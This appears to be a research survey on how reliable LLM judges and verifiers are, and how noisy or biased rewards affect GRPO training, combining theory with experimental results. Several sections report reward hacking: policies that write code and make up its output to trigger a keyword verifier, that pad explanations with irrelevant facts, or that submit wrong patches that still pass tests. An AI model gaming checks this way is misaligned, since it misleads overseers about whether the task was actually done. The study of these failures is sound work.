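The results for theoretical computer science are better. For *TCS-BENCH* (2026), experts picked out 50 correct and 50 incorrect research-level proofs to help design a verifier's prompt. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) reports that the verifier agreed with experts on over 90% of 100 labelled proofs. If these are the same 100, tuning the prompt on them will have raised the figure. Kong and colleagues, by contrast, chose proofs that were hard to judge.

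*TCSAlgBench* accepts a proof if at least two of three GPT-5.5 runs pass it. An author checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. That is encouraging, but a verifier whose acceptances were right only 75% of the time would still pass this check about one time in 18. The check also couldn't detect correct proofs that the verifier had rejected.

Judges can also do better when asked narrow questions. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used a separate judge for each common flaw. The judges were 96% accurate at spotting logical gaps and 91% accurate at spotting arguments that treat a few examples as a proof. They were only 71% accurate at spotting arithmetic mistakes, which a program could check.

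### Papers, patches and agent transcripts

In a long document, a judge must find an error that could be anywhere. Researchers usually report recall, the share of known errors that a system finds. Recall has no fixed chance level, because a system that flagged every sentence would find every error.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers. GPT-5.5, working through a structured review, found 61.3% of them in astrophysics papers and 81.1% in machine learning papers. Most systems found fewer of the subtle errors than of the blatant ones. Errors that authors make themselves may be harder to find than planted ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found just over half of 29 such errors in 26 mathematics and computer science papers.

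False alarms are harder to count. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) notes that models also report illogical or fake errors, and that measuring precision would require experts to check every flagged issue. A model with 60% recall could therefore still be a poor reviewer if most of the errors it reports are false.

For agents that work through many steps, a judge's scores can be reproducible but only partly reflect success. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) had four judges score 792 agent transcripts against rubrics, then compared the scores with a program's check of the final answer. Successful runs scored higher on average, but the association was modest. Some of the mismatch is legitimate, since an agent can do most of the work well and still get the answer wrong.

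Code changes are harder to judge because the tests that accompany a patch can be misleading. The review *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. The review also cites a study in which judges looked for cheating by coding agents. Comparing ten transcripts at once raised a judge's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores across classes) from 0.45 to 0.63, but scores for cheating classed as semantic stayed between 0.0 and 0.4.

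### Expert work in medicine, science and law

Judges appear to do much better than chance on medical and scientific rubrics. *Checking the Checkers* cites false positive and false negative rates of 10.3% and 6.8% for a weak judge on medical items, a balanced accuracy of 91%. On science items, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%, a balanced accuracy of 88%. But a panel of frontier models provided the reference verdicts, so these rates don't count errors that the panel and the judge shared.

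Such averages can hide errors and disagreements on individual answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a rubric on medical ethics required an answer to state that doctors should not override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. One answer concluded that overriding the refusal could be justified, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99. Another answer correctly named the hormone motilin but left out a mechanism that the rubric listed as essential, and judges penalized the omission to very different degrees.

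Judges also tend to be more lenient than people. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) reports that LLM judges passed 55.6% to 62.9% of the items in JudgmentBench, a human-labeled set, while people passed 47.1%. Dropping items on which the judges often disagreed raised their kappa with the human labels from 0.66 to 0.74, but the judges were still more lenient than people.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. All three failed the written judgment, and an LLM judge's marks often differed from the official committee's.

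### How well do people do?

The best-known human baseline comes from GPQA, whose questions have four options. GPQA reported in 2023 that experts in the field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognized. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, despite having web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average.

The skilled outsiders and experts answered four-option questions instead of judging pairs, so their scores can only be compared roughly with scores on pairs. If each person either knew the answer or guessed, the outsiders' 34% corresponds to 56% on pairs, and the experts' 65% corresponds to 77%. The reward models of 2024 scored between 53% and 59% on GPQA pairs, about as well as the outsiders and well below the experts.

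On newer tests, experts also disagree with one another. In Huang and colleagues' blind check of a small sample, two people agreed on 84% of the legal pairs that neither called a tie. Experts gave the olympiad proofs the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. So not all of a judge's remaining disagreements with the labels are mistakes. Ospanov and colleagues left out a comparison with non-experts because the proofs were too specialized.

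Human experts still mark the answers to new research problems. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), thirty specialists reviewed the answers to First Proof's third batch of problems in October 2026.

On one task, AI checkers caught errors that human reviewers had missed. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated 50 published theorems into a formal language and reviewed the translations by hand. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the models found that the published theorem was false without an additional assumption, usually a trivial one. People confirmed these findings.

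### What do the hard cases have in common?

Many of the remaining disputes are about whether a gap matters. A judge may notice that a proof skips a condition, an answer leaves out a mechanism or a reply only partly meets a requirement, but it must then decide whether an expert would mind. Models can be too strict or too lenient. In Sun's test, checkers based on GPT-5.4 rejected valid proofs over unstated conventions, while other judges pass answers that break explicit rules. *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes a similar problem in mathematics papers, where models confuse important errors with harmless typos because both can involve only a couple of symbols.

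Judging is harder when there is no definite final answer. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 a reference answer raised its score by almost nine points on legal decisions but by less than three on legal writing, where many different drafts are acceptable. The reference lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5 on writing, though 124 pairs are too few to be sure. Judging is also harder when the judge lacks the source text or, as in Sun's examples, doesn't know a convention that specialists take for granted.

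The effect of prompt length is less clear. Legal writing has by far the longest prompts, yet Claude scored slightly lower on understanding, where the prompts are less than a quarter as long. GPT-4.1 improved when it judged one requirement at a time, which suggests that having many requirements to check is itself a problem.

Some comparisons appear hard because the test is faulty. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts re-graded six physics benchmarks and found flawed materials or grading in all six, which made frontier models look substantially worse than they were. A near-chance score on a new expert-level test needs the same kind of audit before anyone attributes it to the judge.

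### Do near-chance results come back?

On a fixed set of items, near-chance scores have disappeared as judges improved. GPT-4o scored 56% on the disputed requirements, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83% on the same items.

However, researchers can easily build new sets on which judges score near chance, either by applying JudgeBench's method to a newer model or by selecting items on which current judges disagree. A low score on such a set shows that a judge still fails on some comparisons, but not how common those comparisons are in ordinary use.

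Better generators may also produce new kinds of error. Of the ten invalid proofs in Sun's test, eight came from ordinary language models, one from OpenAI, and one from Aletheia, an agent built for mathematical research. Three simpler checkers, all based on versions of GPT-5.4, accepted Aletheia's flawed proof in every run. The proof's false claims were unfamiliar to the model and presented in a rigorous-looking format. This result fits the earlier finding by Zhou and colleagues that verifiers miss more errors from stronger generators, though one proof can't establish a trend.

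The 2024 and 2026 tests used different subjects, generators and selection rules, so their scores do not show whether the problem is shrinking for good. To find out, researchers would have to build the test the same way for each new generation of models, with new questions, the newest generator and the newest judge.

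## What does theory predict when a near-chance judge supplies the reward in training?

In theory, a policy trained on a judge's verdicts keeps improving if the judge errs at random and accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A judge that prefers the correct answer in 55% of pairs is of little use for a single comparison, but training uses many thousands of verdicts, so a slight lean towards correct answers can add up. On hard problems, however, the improvement may be too slow to be useful.

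### GRPO in four steps

The theory concerns GRPO, the training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round of training on one prompt has four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers, often eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, here 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer's advantage.
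4. The algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If the verifier accepts two of eight answers, those two each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. If it accepts only one, that answer gets +2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that dividing by the standard deviation raises the advantages on questions with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the verifier.

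### From error rates to the speed of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived how quickly a policy learns from an unreliable verifier in *Rate or Fate?*. For a single prompt, p is the probability that the policy answers wrongly. The verifier marks each answer separately, and J is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. If its pairwise accuracy is 55%, J is 0.1.

The derivation follows z, the log-odds of a wrong answer, which equals ln(p/(1 − p)):

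1. A wrong answer with advantage A pushes z by A × (1 − p). A correct answer with advantage A pushes it by −A × p.
2. The policy gives wrong answers with probability p and correct ones with probability 1 − p. The average push on z is therefore −p(1 − p) times the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers.
3. Correct answers earn an average reward of TPR, and wrong ones earn FPR. GRPO subtracts the same group average from both and divides by σ, the standard deviation of the reward. The gap is therefore (TPR − FPR)/σ, or J/σ.
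4. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

Multiplying these together, with η for the learning rate, gives

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

If the verifier accepts a share q of all answers, then σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q = TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p.

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether accuracy rises or falls. When J is above 0, accuracy climbs towards 100%. When J is 0, the policy drifts at random. When J is below 0, the policy unlearns what it knew. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors delay the final result but do not change it as long as J is positive.

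The delay is longest near the end of training. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time. If it sometimes rejects one, the error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so halving it takes twice as much training instead of about 1.4 times as much.

Difficulty slows learning even with a perfect verifier, for which σ is √(p(1 − p)) and the speed is η × [p(1 − p)]^1.5. The speed is highest when half of the answers are wrong and about 46 times lower when 98% are wrong.

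### The test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. A test suite checked each program, and they randomly flipped some of the results to produce the error rates they wanted. Each run used groups of eight and lasted 1,410 steps, and they repeated each setting five times. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy on 594 held-out problems.

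| J | TPR | FPR | Final accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −12.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6 | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0 | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6 | +5.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8 | +8.0 |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted, but the speeds fit less well. According to the formula, a J of −0.1 should change accuracy several times more slowly than a J of 0.3, yet at −0.1 the model lost nearly all its ability within the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that overlong answers may be part of the reason. The training software gave zero reward to any answer over the length limit, which added false rejections and lowered J further.

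The two settings with a J of 0.3 show that the kind of error matters too. A strict verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs helped training more than a lenient one that accepted 70% of wrong programs. One reason, according to the formula, is that the strict verifier's rewards vary less at the starting accuracy (σ is 0.19 instead of 0.44), which should make learning about 2.3 times faster. The theory predicts that the lenient verifier does better by the end of training, but these runs stopped long before that stage.

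No run used a J between 0 and 0.3, so the experiment did not test a judge that is only slightly better than chance.

### A 55% judge on a hard prompt

Under Rad and colleagues' formula, a policy that gets half of its answers wrong learns 10 times slower from a judge that accepts 55% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones than from a perfect verifier. σ is 0.5 in both cases, so the slowdown comes only from J, which is 0.1 for this judge and 1 for a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues do not work out this case themselves.

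When 98% of the answers are wrong, learning is about 36 times slower than with a perfect verifier. A perfect verifier accepts only 2% of the answers, so σ is 0.14, and dividing by it multiplies the advantage of the rare correct answer by about seven. The near-chance judge accepts 45% of the answers, so σ is about 0.5, and dividing by it only doubles the advantage. Raising the share of correct answers from 2% to 50% would take about 21 times as long as with a perfect verifier.

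*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) independently derives the same slowdown. It shows that random errors multiply the average update by J × (σ without errors)/(σ with errors). For Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, the factor is J alone. Training with the 55% judge would then be 10 times slower than with a perfect verifier at every level of difficulty.

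#### What changes with only eight samples

The formula assumes groups large enough to measure σ accurately. If 2% of answers are correct, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. When a group does contain one, its standard deviation is at least 0.33, far above the true σ of 0.14, so a perfect verifier loses much of its advantage. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, the 55% judge is about 14 times slower than a perfect verifier, rather than the 36 times the formula gives.

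*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves a related result, that estimates from small groups understate the advantage of correct answers on very hard prompts. Any group of eight answers that includes a correct one has a success rate of at least 12.5%, even if the model's true success rate on the prompt is much lower, so the correct answer looks less exceptional than it is.

Judges with the same pairwise accuracy can also lead to different training speeds. All three judges in this table have a J of 0.1, and the last three columns show how many times slower training is with each judge than with a perfect verifier.

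| Judge | TPR | FPR | Half wrong, large groups | 98% wrong, large groups | 98% wrong, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.45 | 10 | 36 | 14 |
| Strict | 0.15 | 0.05 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.85 | 6 | 25 | 12 |

#### Most updates follow noise

These are average speeds, and individual updates vary widely around them. With a perfect verifier, all eight answers score zero in the 85% of groups without a correct answer, and those groups leave the policy unchanged. The balanced 55% judge gives mixed marks to 99% of those groups, so the algorithm reinforces some wrong answers over others at random. About 85% of all updates therefore come from groups with no correct answer.

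These updates are harmless in the formula because they only move probability from one wrong answer to another. But a real network uses the same parameters for all answers, so random changes may also affect the correct answers and other prompts.

Even the useful groups give a weak signal. When a group contains exactly one correct answer, the update makes that answer more likely about 55% of the time and less likely about 44% of the time. The judge would have to grade about 100 correct answers before its lean towards them stood out from chance by two standard errors. If 2% of samples are correct, that takes about 5,000 samples, or 625 groups of eight. Training can pool this evidence across similar prompts, but a policy that sees each prompt only a few times learns almost nothing from any one of them.

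Raising the learning rate tenfold would restore the average speed on a half-wrong prompt, but it would also make the random changes ten times larger. Bigger groups help because the random part of the update is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

### What the prediction assumes

#### Random errors

The formula gives every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance. Suppose the judge accepts one kind of wrong answer 90% of the time and all others 40% of the time. If the first kind makes up a tenth of the wrong answers, the overall false positive rate is still 45% and J is still 0.1. But the first kind now earns a higher average reward than a correct answer, which is accepted 55% of the time, so the policy moves towards it. Once it makes up nearly all the wrong answers, J is about 0.55 − 0.90, or −0.35.

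Real verifiers make systematic errors. For example, the Python test suites studied in Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) accept the same wrong program every time it appears. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) warns that J is a poor guide to training when errors are systematic. According to *Checking the Checkers*, no comparable theory yet exists for errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

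Errors may also be correlated within a group of answers to the same prompt. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, ran simple rule-based answer checkers on 24,998 groups of eight maths answers. The errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the prompt, which all eight answers share.

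Correlated errors do not always slow learning more than independent ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, consider a verifier that sometimes reverses every verdict in a group. Each reversal changes the sign of the advantages but not their size. If the verifier reverses 45% of groups, J is 0.1 and the average update is exactly a tenth of the correct one, however hard the prompt is. By contrast, a judge that accepts every answer in a group or rejects them all produces no update.

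#### A constant J

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and a judge's average J can hide large differences between prompts. A judge with a J of 0.3 on easy prompts and −0.1 on hard ones could average 0.1. Training would then improve the policy on the easy prompts and make it worse on the hard ones.

J can also change during training. Rad and colleagues note that the formula still gives the direction of learning at each moment when error rates drift. But Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more errors from stronger generators, so J may fall as the policy improves. If J reaches zero while the policy still makes mistakes, learning stops, and "rate, not fate" no longer holds.

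#### Some correct answers to reinforce

If the policy never gives a correct answer, p stays at 1 regardless of the verifier. GRPO can make a rare correct answer common, but in this model it can't create one the policy has no chance of producing. The same limit applies with a perfect verifier, and in practice an answer with a probability of one in a million is effectively absent.

#### No fixed budget

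A noisy run catches up with a clean one only if training is unlimited. In the Python experiment, the model trained with a verifier whose J was 0.7 was still 2.2 points behind the model trained with a perfect verifier after 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues say their runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would catch up.

The derivation also assumes very small training steps. GRPO usually limits, or clips, how far one update can change the probability of an answer. Rad and colleagues find that clipping does not change the average direction when steps are small, but Plesner and colleagues show that it can invalidate simple scaling rules in practice.

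### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It pulls the policy back towards its starting error rate, so when J is positive, accuracy rises only until this pull balances the push from the reward.

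Random errors weaken the push from the reward but leave the penalty unchanged, so they slow learning and also lower the final accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the policy still ends up better than the starting model, but worse than it would with correct rewards, however long it trains.

Suppose the penalty is set so that training with a perfect verifier raises accuracy on a prompt from 50% to 90%. Under the same formula, training with the balanced 55% judge raises it only to about 59%. On a prompt that starts at 2%, the perfect verifier raises accuracy to about 44%, while the near-chance judge raises it only to 2.1%, because the penalty cancels almost all of the improvement its reward could have produced.

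El Mansouri and colleagues trained two small models on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems, using rewards with a J of 0.1. Qwen3-0.6B finished at 48.4%, compared to 74.3% when trained with correct rewards, and Llama-3.2-1B finished at 35.0%, compared to 65.7%. These runs had both a penalty and a limited budget, so they don't show how much each contributed.

The penalty also helps by holding the policy near its starting accuracy if J is zero and preventing complete collapse if J is negative. *Checking the Checkers* uses the penalty and the limited budget to explain why some studies report that random errors only slow learning, while others report that they lower final accuracy.

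### Why ranking accuracy is too coarse

The J model treats every answer as either right or wrong, but answers can be partly right, and reward models score them on a finer scale. In this setting, Shang and colleagues argue that ranking accuracy is too coarse because it counts every misranked pair as equally bad. Whether an error matters depends on which answer it affects and how likely the policy is to give that answer.

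They analyse a simplified policy with one prompt and a fixed list of possible answers. When the answers have nothing in common, the log-score (logit) that determines an answer's probability grows at a rate of

(current probability of the answer) × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

An answer that the policy already gives often can therefore gain ground faster than a better but rarer one. This leads to three categories of error:

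| Category | Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | A wrong score that is still below the policy's average reward | The answer usually gains no probability |
| Benign | A wrong score for an answer the policy almost never gives | Almost none |
| Beneficial | A low score for a mediocre answer that is more common than the best one | The policy avoids getting stuck on the mediocre answer |
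| Harmful | A higher score for a bad answer than for the best one | The policy may learn to give the bad answer |
| Harmful | A middling score for a bad answer that is more common than the best one | The policy may get stuck on the bad answer |

The least obvious case is a reward error that helps training. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best answer earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. If the policy starts by giving the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, the average reward is −0.62. The best answer's log-score then grows at 0.01 × 1.62 and the mediocre answer's at 0.20 × 1.42, which is about 18 times faster. In the simulations, the policy put most of its probability on the mediocre answer and then stalled. When the mediocre answer was wrongly given −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

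Their main theorem states that the time saved by this error has no upper limit. The rarer the best answer is at the start, the longer a policy with correct rewards can stay stuck. If x is the best answer's starting probability, that policy needs at least on the order of x^(−14/13) units of time to escape, while the policy with the wrong score needs at most on the order of 1/x. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows very slowly as x shrinks, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the delay is large in practice.

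The result also depends on the answers being unrelated. If the mediocre answer shares features with the best one, learning the mediocre answer may help the policy find the best one.

#### Does a better measure predict training?

Shang and colleagues used the theory to adjust the ranking accuracy metric. Their "harm-aware" version does not count a misranked pair as an error if the worse answer's score is below the policy's average, since such an answer should not gain probability. They trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using each of 13 reward models in turn. A separate reward model stood in for the true reward.

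The adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but its correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A reward model's score on pairs, adjusted or not, is therefore weak evidence of how well it will train a policy. Since another model supplied the "true" reward, some of the mismatch may come from that model's errors.

#### When partial credit gets in the way

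The theory also applies when a program checks the responses to determine the reward. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on requests that each had two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint the response met, and the other gave one point only if the response met both.

When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well, though in some cases the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

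If the policy almost never produces a fully correct answer, an all-or-nothing reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. Shang and colleagues cite work in which starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing rewards gave better results than using all-or-nothing rewards from the start. So on the hardest prompts, a score that is wrong about full correctness may still help early in training, provided it favours answers that bring the policy closer to a correct one.

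## What happened when models were trained on unreliable rewards?

The experiments agree more than their titles suggest when their results are grouped by kind of error. Random errors mostly slow training. Wrong labels that repeat a model's own mistakes lower its final accuracy, and errors that a policy can learn to exploit may stall training or wipe out an ability. *Checking the Checkers* draws this conclusion from 58 studies and adds that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

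### Verdicts reversed at random

*Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions. The model scored 4.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, before training and 75.9% after training with correct rewards. It still reached 72.0% when the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, but it did not learn when they were reversed for 50%.

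Reversing a share f of the verdicts makes J equal to 1 − 2f. When 40% are reversed, J is 0.2, the same as for a judge with 60% pairwise accuracy, and when 50% are reversed, J is 0. The theory predicts slow learning at 40% and none at 50%, which is roughly what happened. Llama-3.1-8B fits the theory less well, because it collapsed when the verdicts on only 30% of the questions were reversed and J was still 0.4.

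In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues found a similar tolerance in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks and tested it on 90 others, scoring each program by the share of its three unit tests it passed. In a random share of groups, they reversed every test result. The model's late-training score was 89.0% without reversals. It stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, was two points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially from 40% on. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points below training without reversals to 1.8 points above, so the true loss could be larger than one point.

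It also mattered which results the errors reversed. The table compares runs with the same error rate of 10%.

| What the errors reverse | Best score (%) | Final score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| All results in a group | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| One test for the whole group | 89.3 | 88.1 |
| All results of a single program | 86.4 | 86.3 |
| Single test results | 85.4 | 85.2 |

Errors on single programs scramble the ranking within a group, unlike a whole-group reversal. A judge that marks answers one at a time will rarely reverse a whole group exactly, so its errors probably harm training more than the whole-group results suggest. But most of these settings had only two runs.

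El Mansouri and colleagues measured much larger losses, which may come partly from training without clipping. *Checking the Checkers* reports that restoring clipping in a short test raised the result with noisy rewards by about 6 points.

A test that covers only the training subject can also miss some of the damage. In another experiment that the survey covers, artificial errors lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on a grade-school science test from 73.9% to 43.9%, although the model was not being trained on science.

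### Labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

A rule-based checker with a wrong answer key makes the same mistake every time it grades that question. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that random reversals are therefore a poor model of real training data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on labels taken from its own wrong answers.

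An earlier study had used the same labels and found little harm. Zhu and Kang discovered that many of the "wrong" labels were right, because either the problem had several valid answers or the checker had not recognized an equivalent form. They had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to each problem, compared the labels with that list, and removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

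Training on these labels gave scores 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct ones, 10.0 points lower on the AIME competition and 8.5 points lower on the easier AMC. It worked no better than rewarding any answer in the right format. The loss was smaller when fewer labels were wrong, averaging 1.5 points at 10%.

These labels resemble a judge that shares the policy's blind spots, because they reward the mistake the policy is already inclined to make and reject the correct answer. The policy earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong labels than from correct ones, because it already gave many of the answers that the wrong labels rewarded. Its outputs also became less varied. Given several attempts per problem, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's.

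On a question with a wrong label, J is negative, so the theory predicts that accuracy will fall. But the model's single-attempt accuracy was still somewhat higher after training than before. One likely reason is that Zhu and Kang tested it on other questions, where it could benefit from learning the format and from giving its most frequent answer more consistently.

Changes to the training algorithm did not solve the problem. Five variants of GRPO trained with half of the labels wrong all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO trained with correct labels. One variant corrects for known error rates, but it fell short even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true rates. The correction assumes that errors are random, but these errors depended on the question.

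Human mistakes had similar effects on larger models. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

### Errors that the policy can exploit

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compares patterns of verifier error on adding and subtracting decimal numbers, a task where a program can always compute the right answer. Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. They then built specific faults into the verifier.

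| Fault | What happened |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy in most runs |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects every correct answer in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts numbers close to the right one | Accuracy stalled |
| Accepts any answer that contains a certain keyword | Accuracy stalled or collapsed, depending on the keyword |

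Wrongly rejecting answers did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. For example, when the verifier rejected English, Qwen3 switched to Chinese. Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every answer by about step 50, which left the policy with nothing to learn from.

The rate of false acceptance is not enough to predict the result, as the two keywords show. *Checking the Checkers* reports accuracy of 85.6% with the perfect verifier, 64.3% with the first keyword and 0.6% with the second. The first keyword usually opened an ordinary worked solution, so the model kept doing arithmetic. The second was the name of a programming language, and the model learned to write code and make up the code's output.

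Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the "conditional advantage" of a property t:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) × Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in Sₜ

Sₜ is the set of answers with the property, and A*(y) is the advantage a perfect verifier would give answer y. C(t) is positive if answers with the property are better than average. Rewarding a common property tended to cause collapse when C(t) was negative and usually led to a stall when it was positive. Rare properties with a negative C(t) mostly disappeared before they could do harm.

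A verifier that makes fewer errors can lead to worse training results. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses so that it lay only above or only below the right number, and the final results got worse, especially for OLMo3. They suggest that a one-sided range trains the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Occasional access to a perfect verifier helped. With the verifier used on one step in ten, most runs that would have stalled were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

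#### When a coin flip does less harm than a better verifier

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a chance-level verifier with more accurate ones. The models had to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. A program could compute exactly which facts had determined each decision, so every explanation had a true score. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several faulty versions of that score.

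The second column gives each verifier's pairwise accuracy on test explanations, with ties counted as half. The model's true score was 73.1% before training.

| Verifier | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Verifier's score after training (%) | True score after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | same as true score | 87.1 |
| Checks only the decision | 49.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Checks that the cited facts are enough to settle the decision | 79.2 | 94.0 | 66.7 |
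| Checks that the explanation includes the decisive facts | 86.8 | 97.4 | 69.2 |

Training with the chance-level verifier barely changed the model. Nearly every explanation named the right decision, so all the answers in a group received the same reward, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. With the two more accurate verifiers, the model learned to cite more and more facts, and neither verifier penalized irrelevant ones.

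This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. The size of the effect varied across models and training software, but the verifier that checked only whether the cited facts were enough did worse than the exact verifier in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. An LLM judge in the main experiment did no measurable harm, so judges do not inevitably make lenient errors.

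### Judges as the source of reward

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics using judges whose accuracy they had already measured. The judges compared each answer with a reference solution, and half of the answers in the accuracy test were correct. I calculated the J values below from the measured accuracies and this even split. The last column gives the result as summarized in *Checking the Checkers*.

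| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Approximate J | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0 | 0.22 | worse than at the start |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 0.62 | worse than at the start |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0 | 0.84 | better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8 | 0.90 | better |

A judge that was 81% accurate made the policy worse, even though Lv and colleagues' model learned well from verdicts that were right only 60% of the time. If the judges' errors had been random, all four judges should have improved the policy. Yan and colleagues attribute the harm to biased rewards. The judges may also have been less accurate on the policy's answers than on the test set.

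These results come from one small policy, so they don't establish a general cutoff between 81% and 92%. They are still discouraging for problems without an answer key, because Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 74.4% when Yan and colleagues removed the reference solutions.

In programming, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with judges that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The policy peaked at 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge, close to the 90.0% it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognized over 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one marked more failing results as passing. Each result comes from a single run.

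#### Are cheap judges good enough?

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that check answers to medical, legal and financial questions against a list of weighted requirements. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with up to 12 different judges and had three frontier models score the results.

Gemma 4 26B, an open model, was on average only one point behind the best training judge in each comparison, and grading with it cost 98.8% less than with the frontier models. However, the researchers chose it after seeing the training results, and they never trained a policy with a frontier judge from the scoring panel.

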